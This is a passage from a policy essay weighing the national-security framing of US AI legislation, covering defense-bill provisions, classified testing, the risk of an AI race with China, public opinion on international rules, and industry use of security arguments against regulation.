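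Congress also takes up a defense bill every year, so a provision that is too weak in one year can return in the next. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Nunn–Lugar program, one of history's most successful nonproliferation efforts, began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill and grew through later ones. That precedent is encouraging for Section 6601 but less so for regulating companies, since Nunn–Lugar was a government program and no American industry had a reason to fight it.

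### The case against it

Security language favors dangers that involve an enemy, so loss of control drops out. Romney's bill covered weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control, and the final Section 6601 leaves out autonomy and self-improvement. Supporters of the security framing can reply that Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to study whether people can override advanced AI, and that bills centered on loss of control, such as the Kill Switch Act, did not advance. That reply holds for a single year, but the omission will be harder to correct later if members come to think of AI danger as something that comes from abroad.

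Security framing increases secrecy. S. 2938's tests would be classified, and the NSA may classify its guidance under Section 6601, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency is doing careful work or none. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but drafters can still make a security bill fairly open. The House version of the NSA playbook required a public edition, and Section 1535 requires the unclassified findings to be published.

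*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the idea of a race takes hold. Many people would prefer cooperation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in seven countries chose between packages of AI rules and, on average, favored international over national regulation, most clearly for military AI. Gallup found that most Americans favored multilateral development, though 58 percent of Democrats wanted a large group of allies, compared with 30 percent of Republicans.

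The best answer is that China was already building its own chip industry and would be unlikely to stop if Congress changed its wording. A security bill also doesn't have to name China. S. 2938 and S. 5061 would test American models for dangers that worry every government, but these less provocative bills are the ones that stalled.

Companies can also use national security to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contends that once policymakers equate an AI lead with national security, almost any rule looks like a threat to survival. It cites Amazon's advice to the administration that security is "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". This argument can fail, as it did against the chip bills when Nvidia claimed that American strength depended on its sales. It has been much more successful against rules for American AI developers,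 because the companies, the White House and most of the majority party agreed that the country had to move fast.
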